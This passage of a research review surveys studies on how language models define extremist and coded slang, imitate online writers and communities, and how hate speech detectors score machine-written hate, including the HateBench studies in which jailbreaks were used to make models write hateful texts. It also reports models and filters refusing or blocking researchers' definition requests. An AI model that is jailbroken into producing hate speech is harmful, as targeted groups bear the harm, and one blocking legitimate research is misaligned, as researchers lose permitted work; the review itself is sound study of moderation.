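On Stormfront, a single post helped a lot, and ten posts did little better, bringing the share of correct definitions to 73.5%. Acronyms are a likely reason for the small gain. KLASP, a long-documented Ku Klux Klan sign-off, stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and more posts ending in KLASP would not reveal that.

Sample posts can also mislead the model. When given only one, it sometimes fitted its definition too closely to that post and did worse than with none. In another case, the target was a word that transphobic jokes had taken from the name of a helicopter. All ten sample posts were about actual helicopters, so they didn't help the model with the hostile sense.

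### Context in other communities

Outsiders get lost in cybercrime chats as well as extremist forums. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) studied chats about cybercrime on Discord, a messaging platform organised into semi-private servers. One of the researchers picked 100 messages that looked hard to interpret. Three graduate students in language technology agreed on a reading of each message, and a security expert reviewed it. Other students then judged whether interpretations by people and two of OpenAI's open models from 2025 matched these readings.

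GPT-OSS-120B matched the reference on 37 messages when it saw each message alone, and on 58 when it also saw the 20 messages before and the 20 after. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B went from 33 to 41 with the same added context. The students matched on an average of 2.7 messages when they saw each message alone, 5.3 when they also saw the 40 surrounding messages, and 62.7 once they could read the channel's whole history, search the web and consult a language model.

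The comparison favors the models somewhat, because an author picked messages that a person would find hard, and the students were neither criminals nor moderators. The figure of 62.7 favors the students, though, because they wrote the reference readings themselves after doing that part of the exercise. The models' gain from surrounding messages is more reliable, because both conditions use the same messages and references.

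Many of the models' remaining errors came from words with a plausible innocent meaning. In one message, the model gave the everyday meaning of a phrase that was being used as code for child sexual abuse material. In another, it took an abbreviation for an Australian department store to be something to do with discounts. The surrounding chat would not have made the abbreviation clear to a reader who didn't know the store.

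Opioid slang raises the same problem of double meanings on a much larger scale. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, took all 5,895 tweets containing "smack" from a one per cent sample of Twitter for September 2022. Only 28 were about heroin, so a word list that flags every "smack" would be wrong more than 99% of the time. GPT-5, released in 2025, flagged 30 tweets, and 25 of those were about heroin. The human annotator had been unsure about the other five. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 of the 28 but flagged 72 tweets, so a human reviewer would have more to sort through.

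Carpenter and colleagues also tested slang that no model could have learned. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same ambiguous words in other senses, and replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recognised an average of 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. Before the replacement, each model had classified at least 90% of the tweets correctly. The models could therefore often work out what an unknown word referred to from the rest of the sentence.

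The evidence from Chinese is less encouraging. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) studies Google Maps reviews in which Chinese speakers hide their opinions from outsiders, usually by replacing words with others that sound alike. "Newspaper eat" is an English rendering of a Chinese phrase that sounds like "not tasty" when spoken quickly. The dataset has 7,744 reviews, of which 900 are coded. Three models from 2025 detected coded reviews with F1 scores of 0.78 (DeepSeek-V3.2), 0.77 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.74 (GPT-5-mini). Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.56 and 0.46.

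Wan and colleagues then asked the models to guess how many stars the reviewer had given, and measured the error as the average squared difference in stars. Replacing the coded expressions with their plain meanings cut GPT-5-mini's error from 0.68 to 0.55 and Llama's from 1.30 to 0.89, but hardly changed the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.2. For reviews with two to four stars, GPT-5-mini did better when the coded expressions were blanked out than when they were replaced with their plain meanings.

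One reason may be that a plain translation loses the tone. The most frequent coded expression in the collection replaces the Chinese word for "of" with a similar-sounding character just to be cute, so decoding it adds no information about the restaurant.

Only one of these recent studies of slang includes a model released in 2026, and it covers harmless language. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) collected 1,024 sentences containing queer slang from Urban Dictionary, a website where users explain slang with examples. They had models define the terms, either alone or with an example sentence and a prompt about queer slang, and checked 50 definitions by hand for each model and condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% of the terms correctly when they appeared alone and all 50 correctly with the sentence and prompt, though with a sample of 50 the true error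 rate could still be several per cent.

Without the example sentence, both models whose answers were checked by hand tended to give the everyday meaning of words such as "bear", which in gay slang describes a type of man. Both models also struggled with rare or newly built words. A test for memorised text suggested that Claude had seen many of the example sentences in training, though the correct definitions came from other sources.

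The table gives the share of words or messages that each model interpreted correctly, with and without extra information.

| Study | Language | Model | Bare word or message | With context | What the context was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Kock and colleagues | Incel vocabulary | Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 44.7% | 90.3% | Forum name, instructions and ten posts |
| Okatsu and colleagues | Cybercrime chat | GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 37% | 58% | 40 surrounding messages |
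| Okatsu and colleagues | Cybercrime chat | GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 33% | 41% | 40 surrounding messages |
| Denitto and Savoldi | Queer slang | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 70% | 100% | Slang prompt and one sentence |
| Denitto and Savoldi | Queer slang | Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 64% | 90% | Slang prompt and one sentence |

The percentages are not comparable between studies because the words and the grading differ, but in every row the model did much better with context. In all the successful set-ups, the model saw the word in use. Wan and colleagues' decoding gave the models a meaning instead, and the benefit was uneven.

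### Judging whether a use is hostile

None of the tests so far required a model to say whether the writer was attacking anyone. The closest early attempt concerned dog whistles. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave four models 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, and asked them to say whether one was present, identify it and define it. GPT-4's accuracy was 85% on presence, 60% on identification and 55% on definition. Crowd workers who answered the same questions, choosing the word and its definition from a list, scored 67%, 49% and 47%. A model could correctly detect a dog whistle but pick the wrong word, usually one that was provocative but not coded.

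GPT-4 did much better at a narrower task. Kruk and colleagues gave it the coded meaning of a term and about ten sentences containing the term, some coded and some innocent, and asked which were coded. They repeated the question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed. Up to 96.2% of the sentences GPT-4 then marked as coded were correctly identified, but this filtering also made it miss more of the coded ones.

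The researchers used this method, with three repetitions, on about 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a known dog whistle. GPT-4 marked 16,550 as coded, or about one in six. When they checked 400 of these by hand, only 85.3% were correctly marked, or 89.4% counting passages where the word had a different coded meaning from the one in the glossary.

Most of the remaining errors involved people talking about the prejudice without sharing it. In 2001 the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney told the House that Muslims abroad feared the American campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. GPT-4 marked her use of "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle. It correctly linked the word to the prejudice, but McKinney was warning against that association.

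Newer models make similar mistakes about extremism. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 31B to search a large collection of web text for extremist documents, based on three published definitions of extremism, and GPT-4o mini to check the results. Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 documents that both models had flagged. She judged ten to be extremist and six more to be hate speech without an extremist narrative. The others included news reports about extremist attacks, angry partisan writing and political discussions from countries whose context she could not reconstruct. The sample is small, but a moderator who acted on these flags would have removed news coverage.

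### Further training on extremist posts

Encoder classifiers cannot take a prompt full of sample posts, so they need domain adaptation instead. de Kock and colleagues started from XLM-T, an encoder already trained on social media posts in many languages. They hid words in about nine million posts from each forum and trained the model to predict the hidden words, which requires no labels. They then trained it on labelled posts to classify content.

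The main test used labelled posts from a different collection of radical content, mostly jihadist and alt-right. The two tasks were to rate how urgently a post calls for intervention and how radical it is. A smaller test used an existing collection of hate speech against immigrants and women. The table shows macro F1 on English text, in per cent.

| Forum posts used for adaptation | Urgency of intervention | Degree of radicalisation | Hate against immigrants | Hate against women |
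|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Incels | 68.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

The gains on radical content are modest but mostly statistically significant. They were larger when the model learned a related task at the same time. With Incels posts and joint training to predict a post's ideology, the radicalisation score rose by 5.2 points. French scores did not improve consistently, which is unsurprising because the forum posts are mainly in English.

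On hate speech, only posts from the forum that matched the target helped, by about one point. On the urgency task, posts by incels improved the rating of jihadist and alt-right material, but posts from Stormfront did not, even though Stormfront is much closer to the alt-right.

De Kock and colleagues infer that radical communities share features of language, because the model benefited from text from an unrelated ideology and did well when the forums were combined. That may be right, but millions of posts from any active forum might also have helped by giving the model more informal argument to learn from. They did not adapt a model on an ordinary forum of the same size, such as one about football, which would separate the two explanations.

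### How far filtered training data explain the failures

De Kock and colleagues suspect that filtering weakens a model's grasp of extremist vocabulary. Llama 3.3's score of 44.7% on bare incel terms fits this, but filtering cannot be the whole explanation.

A good deal of extremist text remains in training data. Nikolaev and Mattheis searched for it in Dolma, the open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models. They estimate that about 100 documents in a random sample of 200,000, or one in 2,000, contain extremist narratives or hate speech. Dolma has roughly five billion documents apart from computer code, so the same rate would give 2.5 million. Even if they overcounted tenfold, there would still be about 250,000.

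They call their estimate a lower bound because they could not check the documents that the models did not flag. The share of correct flags is based on the 30 documents that Mattheis read. They also did not test whether models trained on Dolma understand extremist language. A quarter of a million documents could include many essays and comment threads but very little of a particular forum's slang, so the estimate shows that extremist documents get through filtering, but not how much of the vocabulary does.

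Models also fail on language that a toxicity filter would have no reason to remove, such as a restaurant review in coded Chinese or the abbreviation for a department store. Like incel slang, these expressions are rare or have a much more common everyday meaning. However, GPT-OSS-120B interpreted 37 of the 100 cybercrime messages without context, so it must have learned a good part of that vocabulary in training.

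The rise from 44.7% to 90.3% is the best evidence on what the filters might have damaged. If filtering had left Llama 3.3 unable to reason about extremist talk, ten posts would not have restored that ability. Filtering may well explain part of the missing vocabulary, but none of these studies measured how much by training two models that differ only in the filter and having them define the same words.

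Safety measures can also stop a model from giving an answer it may know. Llama 3.3 occasionally refused to define a term because the term contained hate speech, mostly when the prompt did not mention research. In Kruk and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini and the open model Mixtral often gave no answer about dog whistles, and Gemini's service blocked output even after the researchers turned off its adjustable filters. GPT-4's content filter rejected 267 of the 5,895 "smack" tweets. The annotator had marked none of those 267 as being about heroin, so the rejections did little harm in that search, but in a search for hate speech the rejected posts could include the ones the moderator is looking for.

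### Sample posts for the moderator's model

The claim under test assumes that sample posts from a closed group help a language model write like its members. Such posts also help a model understand the group's language. In a test by de Kock and colleagues, a 2024 model given ten posts could define nine in ten incel terms. The same posts should therefore help a moderator's model read imitations of the group, though this is an inference, because the study tested definitions and not moderation. Platforms are well placed to use such posts, since they already hold the past posts of the groups they host.

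In their tests, sample posts made most models more likely to say that a word was in-group language, so the models caught more real cases but also raised more false alarms. De Kock and colleagues suspect that the prompt caused this by saying that the posts came from an extremist forum. If a moderator's program looks up an ordinary word, finds it on Stormfront and shows the model the results, the model could raise a false alarm about a user who has never visited the site. A search for a word returns posts that use it in any sense, as the ten posts about helicopters show. Someone also has to notice that a word needs looking up, which other programs try to automate.

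Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, come closest to a direct test, with mixed results. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on posts that annotators had labelled as implicitly misogynistic. In Italian Facebook comments, the detection rate rose from 77.1% to 89.1% when the model saw the headline each comment responded to. Adding a slang dictionary brought the best result to 91.6%, though only about a tenth of the comments contained a word from the dictionary.

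On English posts, the dictionary lowered the detection rate from 96.6% to 80.6%. Crescenzi and colleagues point out that many of these posts contain slurs or crude jokes, so the model needed little help with them. That explains why the dictionary didn't improve detection, but not why the rate fell by 16 points. The dictionary entries can hardly have made the words look innocent, because the program chose the offensive sense whenever a word had several. Every post in the test was misogynistic, so the results also cannot show whether the dictionary prevented any false alarms.

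The dictionary did improve the model's explanations in some cases. For example, the model explained an incel insult for women as something that women wear, but identified it as an insult when given the dictionary. The model misinterpreted another post despite having the right definition. Incels believe that women can always find a partner, so the writer was mocking the idea that a woman could be lonely, but the model explained the post as a comment on promiscuity. A definition of the insult could not convey the belief behind the post. Posts in which incels argue about that belief might, but Crescenzi and colleagues gave the model dictionary entries, encyclopedia articles and passages from feminist scholarship, and no forum posts.

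## How well language models write in-group language

A model that can define a group's words will not necessarily write like its members. There are three tests of an imitation, and a text can pass one and fail another:

- Statistical likeness: the text resembles the group's real writing in measurable ways, such as word choice, sentence length and emotional tone. Software does the judging.
- Acceptance by members: people who belong to the group, or the person whose style the model copied, take the text for the real thing.
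- Correct meaning: the words have the sense that the group gives them, and the text conveys what its author intended.

A post that calls a lonely man a "Chad" could match incel posts in vocabulary, length and tone, but any incel would notice the mistake. A post assembled from old forum posts could pass a statistical comparison, but a regular who remembers the originals could still recognize it. Genuine posts can also fail these tests, for example when a long-standing member writes an unusually formal post.

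Most research measures how statistically similar machine-written text is to the group's own writing, because software can easily compare thousands of texts. A few studies have asked people to judge the text, but none of those described here asked members of a hostile group.

### Slang that models make up

Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared 58,197 slang usages from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. Each usage consisted of a term, a definition and at least one example sentence. Some runs let the model express any meaning, while others gave it a meaning from the dictionary. In both settings, one version required a new word, one required an existing word in a new sense, and one let the model choose.

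When they could choose, both models mainly coined new words, while the dictionary had a more even mix of new words and old words with new senses (reuses). Wu and Sun write in one sentence that GPT-4o "only produced 3 coinages out of 1,000 generations", but they almost certainly meant 3 reuses. They describe their chart of the proportions as showing that both models strongly favoured coinages, and the free choices they print as examples include "jugglework", "techtime" and "cringeflash". They report that giving GPT-4o dictionary meanings reduced the imbalance but left reuse much rarer than in human slang.

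The preference for coining words matters because in-group language works only if members already share it. Nobody understands a coined word without explanation until a group adopts it, and a dog whistle has to be an ordinary expression. GPT-4o coins words by default, but when Wu and Sun required existing words, it used ones that were almost as unexpected in their sentences as human slang. On a measure of how unlikely a word is according to another model, the average score was 26.3 for GPT-4o and 28.7 for people. People's new senses ranged from close to the ordinary meaning to very remote, with about twice the spread of GPT-4o's.

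The human definitions also dealt more with sex, money and swearing, while GPT-4o's dealt more with energy, excitement, laughter and pleasant surprises. Wu and Sun suspect this is because models are trained to be inoffensive. A slang dictionary may exaggerate the contrast, since people most enjoy recording rude words, but the default language of a model that favors cheerful subjects is still far from that of an angry forum.

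GPT-4o was much better at recognising real slang. It chose the right definition from four options 98.9% of the time, although the wrong options were random and so easy to rule out. Nobody read and judged the invented slang, so the comparison is evidence only of statistical similarity. It also covers slang in general, not the vocabulary of any one group.

### Imitating a person from samples

Most studies of imitation are about individual writers, partly because forensic linguists already have methods for deciding who wrote a text. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, could imitate 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Each model received five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text, and had to write that text in the author's style.

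All the judges were programs. One was a verifier trained on human writing to decide whether two texts have the same author. It was right about 88 to 91% of the time on human texts. Another was GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

| Kind of writing | Verifier says "same author", no samples | With five samples | GPTZero says "human", no samples | With five samples |
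|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9 | 97.4 | 0.4 | 20.5 |
| Email | 86.0 | 96.4 | 1.9 | 54.3 |
| Reddit | 53.3 | 65.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 |
| Blogs | 10.4 | 21.3 | 0.8 | 18.7 |

The model scored high on news and email, but it did nearly as well with no samples. The verifier compared each machine text with the real text behind the summary, and their shared subject probably explains much of the agreement. Machine-written blogs also shared a subject with the real ones, but the verifier still rejected about four in five. The models did worst on informal writing, the kind common on forums.

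GPTZero's results also depended on which company made the model. It classified fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's news articles, Reddit posts and blogs as human, even when the model was given writing samples. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is tuned to detect OpenAI's models, so the low rates may reflect the detector as much as the quality of the imitation.

Newer models did not do much better on a stricter test. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models from late 2025. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers whose style varied little from review to review, gave each model three reviews by one person and had it imitate that person in a review of a different kind of product. They compared the texts using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author lie close together.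 An imitation succeeded if its distance from the samples was below a threshold, the distance that best separated pairs of real reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of its reviews. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%, and GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 in none.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to sentences in the samples, and 690 even when the instructions forbade copying. No other model copied more than 47, and the reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between one set of three reviews and another. Gupta and Ishihara would have credited Gemini with a skill for style that it had not shown if they had looked only at distances.

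Most of the other models made the opposite error, reusing fewer of the author's phrases than the author did. People repeat their pet phrases whatever they are reviewing. In-group language consists largely of such phrases, so a model that avoids repeating its samples would lose some of the language that marks a writer as a member of the group.

Gupta and Ishihara also found that five of the six models more easily imitated writers whose reviews resembled one another, with correlations between about 0.4 and 0.7. An unusual style made no reliable difference.

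*Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, August 2026) tested a much older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro from 2023. The researchers gave it a user's earlier comments on r/science, Reddit's heavily moderated science forum, and had it write a comment as that user in another thread where the user had actually commented. Existing classifiers then labelled the real and the machine-written comments. Counting only features that the real comment clearly had, the model matched its form (question or statement) 91% of the time, its formality 74% and its emotions about 60%. It did worst on anger, where its comments matched the real ones on whether anger was present only 54% of the time.

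Jain and colleagues conclude that the model understated joy and overstated anger, but their statistics show the opposite. They define each difference as the user's score minus the model's, so the strongly negative test statistic for joy (−29.8) means the model's comments were more joyful than the users', and the strongly positive one for anger (43.0) means the model's comments were less angry. The statistic for formality is also negative, and from it they correctly conclude that the model was more formal than the users. The corrected reading agrees with the other studies, in which models are too polite and too cheerful.

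### Instructions, samples, retrieval and further training

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies that adds the four forms of style conditioning one at a time. Pagan and colleagues had nine open models, most of them small (4 to 8 billion parameters), reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics. For each set-up, they trained an encoder classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing.

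Describing the user's interests and style in the instructions had almost no effect, and sometimes made the replies easier to detect. With a description alone, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Similarly, Gupta and Ishihara found that more detailed style instructions, combined with the ban on copying, made little difference to five of their models and made Grok 4.1 Fast worse.

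Sample texts helped more. Adding ten of the user's past replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Samples beyond the first few do not seem to help much, since Wang and colleagues saw little change in any of their measures between two samples and ten.

The results on retrieval appear to conflict. When Pagan and colleagues added the user's earlier posts, retrieved for their similarity to the conversation, accuracy fell by another 2 to 10 points. When Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the target text, which works much like retrieval, their verifier recognised the author less often, with the rate on Reddit posts falling from 68% to 53%, averaged over three models.

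Pagan and colleagues added the retrieved texts to a set of ordinary samples, while Wang and colleagues used them in place of ordinary samples, so the model saw the author writing on only one subject. The studies also used different judges. GPTZero's verdicts hardly changed when Wang and colleagues switched to topic-matched samples, so the generated texts seemed about as human as before but less like the particular author.

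The evidence on further training is also mixed. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*. They collected replies to political posts on X in English and German, and gave Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025, three earlier replies by a user and a new post to answer. One version of the model had no extra training, and the other had trained on 5,000 examples from other users in the same language. Münker and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify whether a reply came from a person, the model without extra training or the model with it. The table shows the F1, in per cent, for each kind of reply with their best combination of features.

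| Source of the reply | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 67 |
| Qwen3 8B with sample replies only | 80 | 83 |
| Qwen3 8B with sample replies and further training | 64 | 69 |

Further training made Qwen3 8B's replies much harder to detect, though not impossible. Without it, the model wrote more complicated sentences than people did and expressed positive emotion far more often. Pagan and colleagues used further training on top of samples and retrieval, and its effect varied. It helped mainly with models that had already gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it often made other models easier to detect. Qwen3 8B is instruction-tuned, so the two results are compatible.

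Models without instruction tuning also produced the best imitations in Pagan and colleagues' study, with detection accuracies of about 75 to 85% in the models' best set-ups. The one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, did no better than smaller related models. Instruction tuning seems to make models worse at imitating people online, and size alone doesn't seem to help.

More human-sounding replies were also less similar in meaning to the user's real reply. On Bluesky, the median similarity (where 1 means the same content) fell from 0.34 with a description alone to 0.28 with the best set-up. Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 replies to every post, then picked the one closest in meaning to the real reply and the one most human in style. These were the same reply only 5 to 10% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. They see a trade-off between style and meaning. But a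 reply can differ from the real one and still make sense, so these scores are only indirect evidence on the test of correct meaning.

### What human readers accept

Human readers are easier to fool than the classifiers. For *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B replace every comment in Reddit discussions, keeping the same structure and roughly the same lengths. The models received simple instructions to behave like Reddit users, with no samples. The 203 participants saw the real and artificial discussions side by side and chose the one they thought was human. They were right in 61% of 1,205 judgements. GPT-4o's discussions were easier to spot (66%) than Llama's (56%).

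Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the resulting error rate of 39% exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test, which judges whether a machine can pass as human in conversation. That threshold is lenient for a choice between two options, where guessing produces 50% errors. Only Llama came close to 50%, the rate at which its writing would be indistinguishable from a human's.

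The 58 best-performing participants explained afterwards how they had recognized the machine-written text. Most (82.5%) mentioned style, including excessive formality and politeness, and a lack of slang, typing errors and swearing. The paper's text and table differ on how common each cue was, so the cues' ranking is uncertain.

Software can spot machine-written texts that readers accept as genuine, partly because the classifiers in these studies had trained on many labelled examples of the same model's writing and could combine small regularities. Participants saw only a handful of discussions and had no feedback.

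Software that detects machine-written text also uses evidence that no reader would look for. After Pagan and colleagues improved their models' replies, average word length was the most useful single feature for telling them from human replies. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to identify whether a review came from a human or from one of six models, and it was right about 87% of the time using only how often each word appeared. The list of its most useful words contains "don't", "I've" and several other contractions twice, most likely because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters.

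Verification software decides whether a particular person wrote a text, while a reader normally only judges whether it is plausible. Gupta and Ishihara warn that even the weaker models' reviews could deceive an ordinary recipient who is not checking the style. Conversely, Gemini 3 Pro's reviews were close to the originals in the embedding model because it had copied sentences from them, but someone who knew the originals would recognise the copying.

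Bouleimen and colleagues used paid volunteers and general topics such as food, sport and health, so the participants' judgments are evidence about outsiders. Regulars on a forum know its habits and might notice more, but they would see a post with no genuine one beside it and no warning that a machine might have written it.

For *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), researchers showed 19 users of X 20 machine-written posts imitating them, five each from DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models, and asked how likely they were to have written them. As a check, the researchers mixed in two of each user's own posts. They had to exclude seven of the 19 users who did not reliably rate their own posts as probably theirs, which shows that even the real author can be a poor judge of a short text.

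Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, infer what a community accepts from its behaviour. Replies that survive moderation and attract engagement tend to resemble one another, and a model can learn from that pattern without labelled examples. They tested this on communities that included eating disorder support groups and Russian-language forums documenting conflict. Human annotators, community experts and other models preferred the resulting replies to those of models that had only instructions or ordinary further training. But these comparisons were only between models, so they don't show whether a community member would have accepted any of the replies. They also caution that what a community leaves up reflects who holds power in it and who takes part, and isn't the same as what it endorses.

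### From ordinary communities to hostile ones

These studies all concern ordinary writers, but some of the findings probably apply to extremist forums. Samples of a forum's posts are likely to help a model more than a description of its style, since a description leaves out most of the forum's phrases. Consistent writers are easier to imitate, which suggests that a forum whose members repeat the same few formulas would be easier to copy than a varied one, though nobody has tested this with groups.

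Models' polite, cheerful writing should stand out more on a hostile forum, where insults and contempt are normal. Even in Pagan and colleagues' best set-ups, toxicity remained one of the three best clues to machine authorship on X and Reddit. Bouleimen and colleagues explain this clue by noting that models use much less toxic language than people. In Münker and colleagues' study, further training reduced the excess cheerfulness of the models' replies, so this obstacle can be lessened. Models may also refuse hateful requests altogether.

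The findings on human readers are harder to apply to closed groups. Members of these groups have reasons to distrust newcomers that people reading about food on Reddit do not. They also know words that outsiders get wrong, and none of the imitation studies checked whether models used specialised vocabulary correctly. A model can write a believable product review without knowing any in-group words. Llama 3.3 70B's success at defining incel terms is the closest evidence, but defining a word is easier than using it where a member would. Rare terms missing from a model's training data would make the difference larger.

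The age of the models also limits what these results can show. The newest models these studies identify by version are Gupta and Ishihara's, from late 2025, and several other studies used models from 2023 or 2024. The models available in December 2026 may imitate better, but they may also be less like the unpolished text predictors that imitated best in Pagan and colleagues' tests.

A text that fails these tests could still get past moderation. The classifiers that exposed the imitations had learned to detect machine-written text, often from one particular model, whereas developers train hate speech classifiers to separate hateful posts from harmless ones. An imitation that members would find unconvincing could therefore receive a low score for hate, and a convincing one could receive a high score because it repeats the group's slurs.

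## What happened when classifiers were tested on machine-written hate speech

Two of the most thorough tests of hate speech classifiers on machine-written text are a 2025 benchmark and its September 2026 replication. In both, language models wrote about social groups in ordinary English, without subcultural slang. The studies therefore test only one part of the claim, that classifiers miss hate because a machine wrote it.

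### HateBench and its replication

For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write short texts about 34 groups, including Hindus, refugees, women and people with impaired hearing. They asked for something negative about the group in half of the requests and something positive or neutral in the other half. They added a jailbreak, an instruction meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, to two thirds of the requests. Three of the researchers, all specialists in hate speech, labelled the 11,016 replies by hand. After they removed 3,178 refusals, 7,838 texts remained, of which 3,641 were hateful. Jailbroken models wrote 91% of the hateful texts.

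They then ran eight detectors on the texts: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and six open encoder classifiers. They used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than its better-known toxicity score.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the exercise with the same six models plus GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They obtained 16,524 replies, of which 10,953 were usable and 5,054 hateful. They also reran the detectors on the 2025 texts and added a newer version of OpenAI's moderation model.

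The detectors did fairly well. They caught 76% to 90% of the hateful texts in the original study and 68% to 87% of the new texts in the replication. But encoder classifiers caught less than a fifth of the soft hate in SoftHateBench, which was also machine-written. How the hostility is expressed therefore seems to matter far more than whether a machine wrote it.

### Machine-written text and human posts

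Shen and colleagues also tested the eight detectors on comments that people had posted on YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Each detector's score on these comments can be compared with its score on text from each of six models, and the detector scored higher on the machine text in 46 of the 48 comparisons. In the replication, which scored the same texts, the count was also 46 of 48. The table gives the replication's F1 for five of the detectors. LFTW and TweetHate are open encoder classifiers, and the last row is the F1 of a program that flags every text.

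| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | OPT | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.933 | 0.613 | 0.919 | 0.593 | 0.484 |
| OpenAI moderation (2024 version) | 0.941 | 0.658 | 0.928 | 0.614 | 0.520 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.913 | 0.608 | 0.908 | 0.617 | 0.593 |
| LFTW | 0.907 | 0.664 | 0.917 | 0.568 | 0.549 |
| TweetHate | 0.909 | 0.746 | 0.951 | 0.579 | 0.663 |
| Flag everything | 0.836 | 0.469 | 0.762 | 0.430 | – |

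The last row shows how much these scores depend on the share of hateful texts, which is about 72% for GPT-3.5, 31% for GPT-4 and 27% for OPT.

The replication's scores are also on a different scale from the original's. Shen and colleagues reported macro F1, which covers harmless as well as hateful texts, and gave Perspective 0.878 on GPT-3.5 text, 0.621 on GPT-4 text and 0.679 on human comments. Becker and colleagues appear to have used the F1 for hateful texts alone. Calculated from the original figures, that score is about 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4, almost exactly what Becker and colleagues report. They describe their results as better than the original ones on GPT-3.5 text and considerably worse on human comments, but much of both differences probably comes from the change of measure. It is therefore uncertain how much harder the human comments were to classify, although they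 were generally harder by both measures.

Newer detectors show the same tendency. In November 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*PersonaHate*, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on the machine-written HateBench texts and on three collections of human posts. Eleven scored highest on the HateBench texts. The table gives F1, in per cent, for five of the detectors.

| Detector | HateBench (machine) | HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | Davidson (Twitter) | YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments |
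|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 89.2 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 85.5 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 87.1 | 87.5 | 69.9 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 89.0 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 88.4 | 83.6 | 77.8 | 62.1 |

These collections also differ in their share of hateful texts and in how clear their labels are. The HateBench labellers agreed closely, most of all on GPT-4's texts, which suggests that the hate in them was blunt. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose simple requests and call their main test the best case for the detectors. The results therefore do not show that machine-written hate is easy to catch in general, but they do count against the idea that hate is harder to detect just because a machine wrote it.

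### Why scores fell on GPT-4's text

Shen and colleagues found that every detector scored lower on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's, and they inferred that detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer, more capable models. This finding seems to give the most support to the claim under test.

The paper's own measurements suggest swearing as another explanation. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its harmless texts, against 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4, so it wrongly flagged about 390 of GPT-4's 726 harmless texts.

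Perspective's macro F1 of 0.621, combined with that many false alarms, implies that it caught about 315 of the 321 hateful texts GPT-4 wrote, or 98%. The same calculation gives about 94% for GPT-3.5, so Perspective caught a slightly larger share of the hate written by the newer model. Its score dropped because of false alarms, which are a serious fault in a moderation system but don't show that hate speech evaded it.

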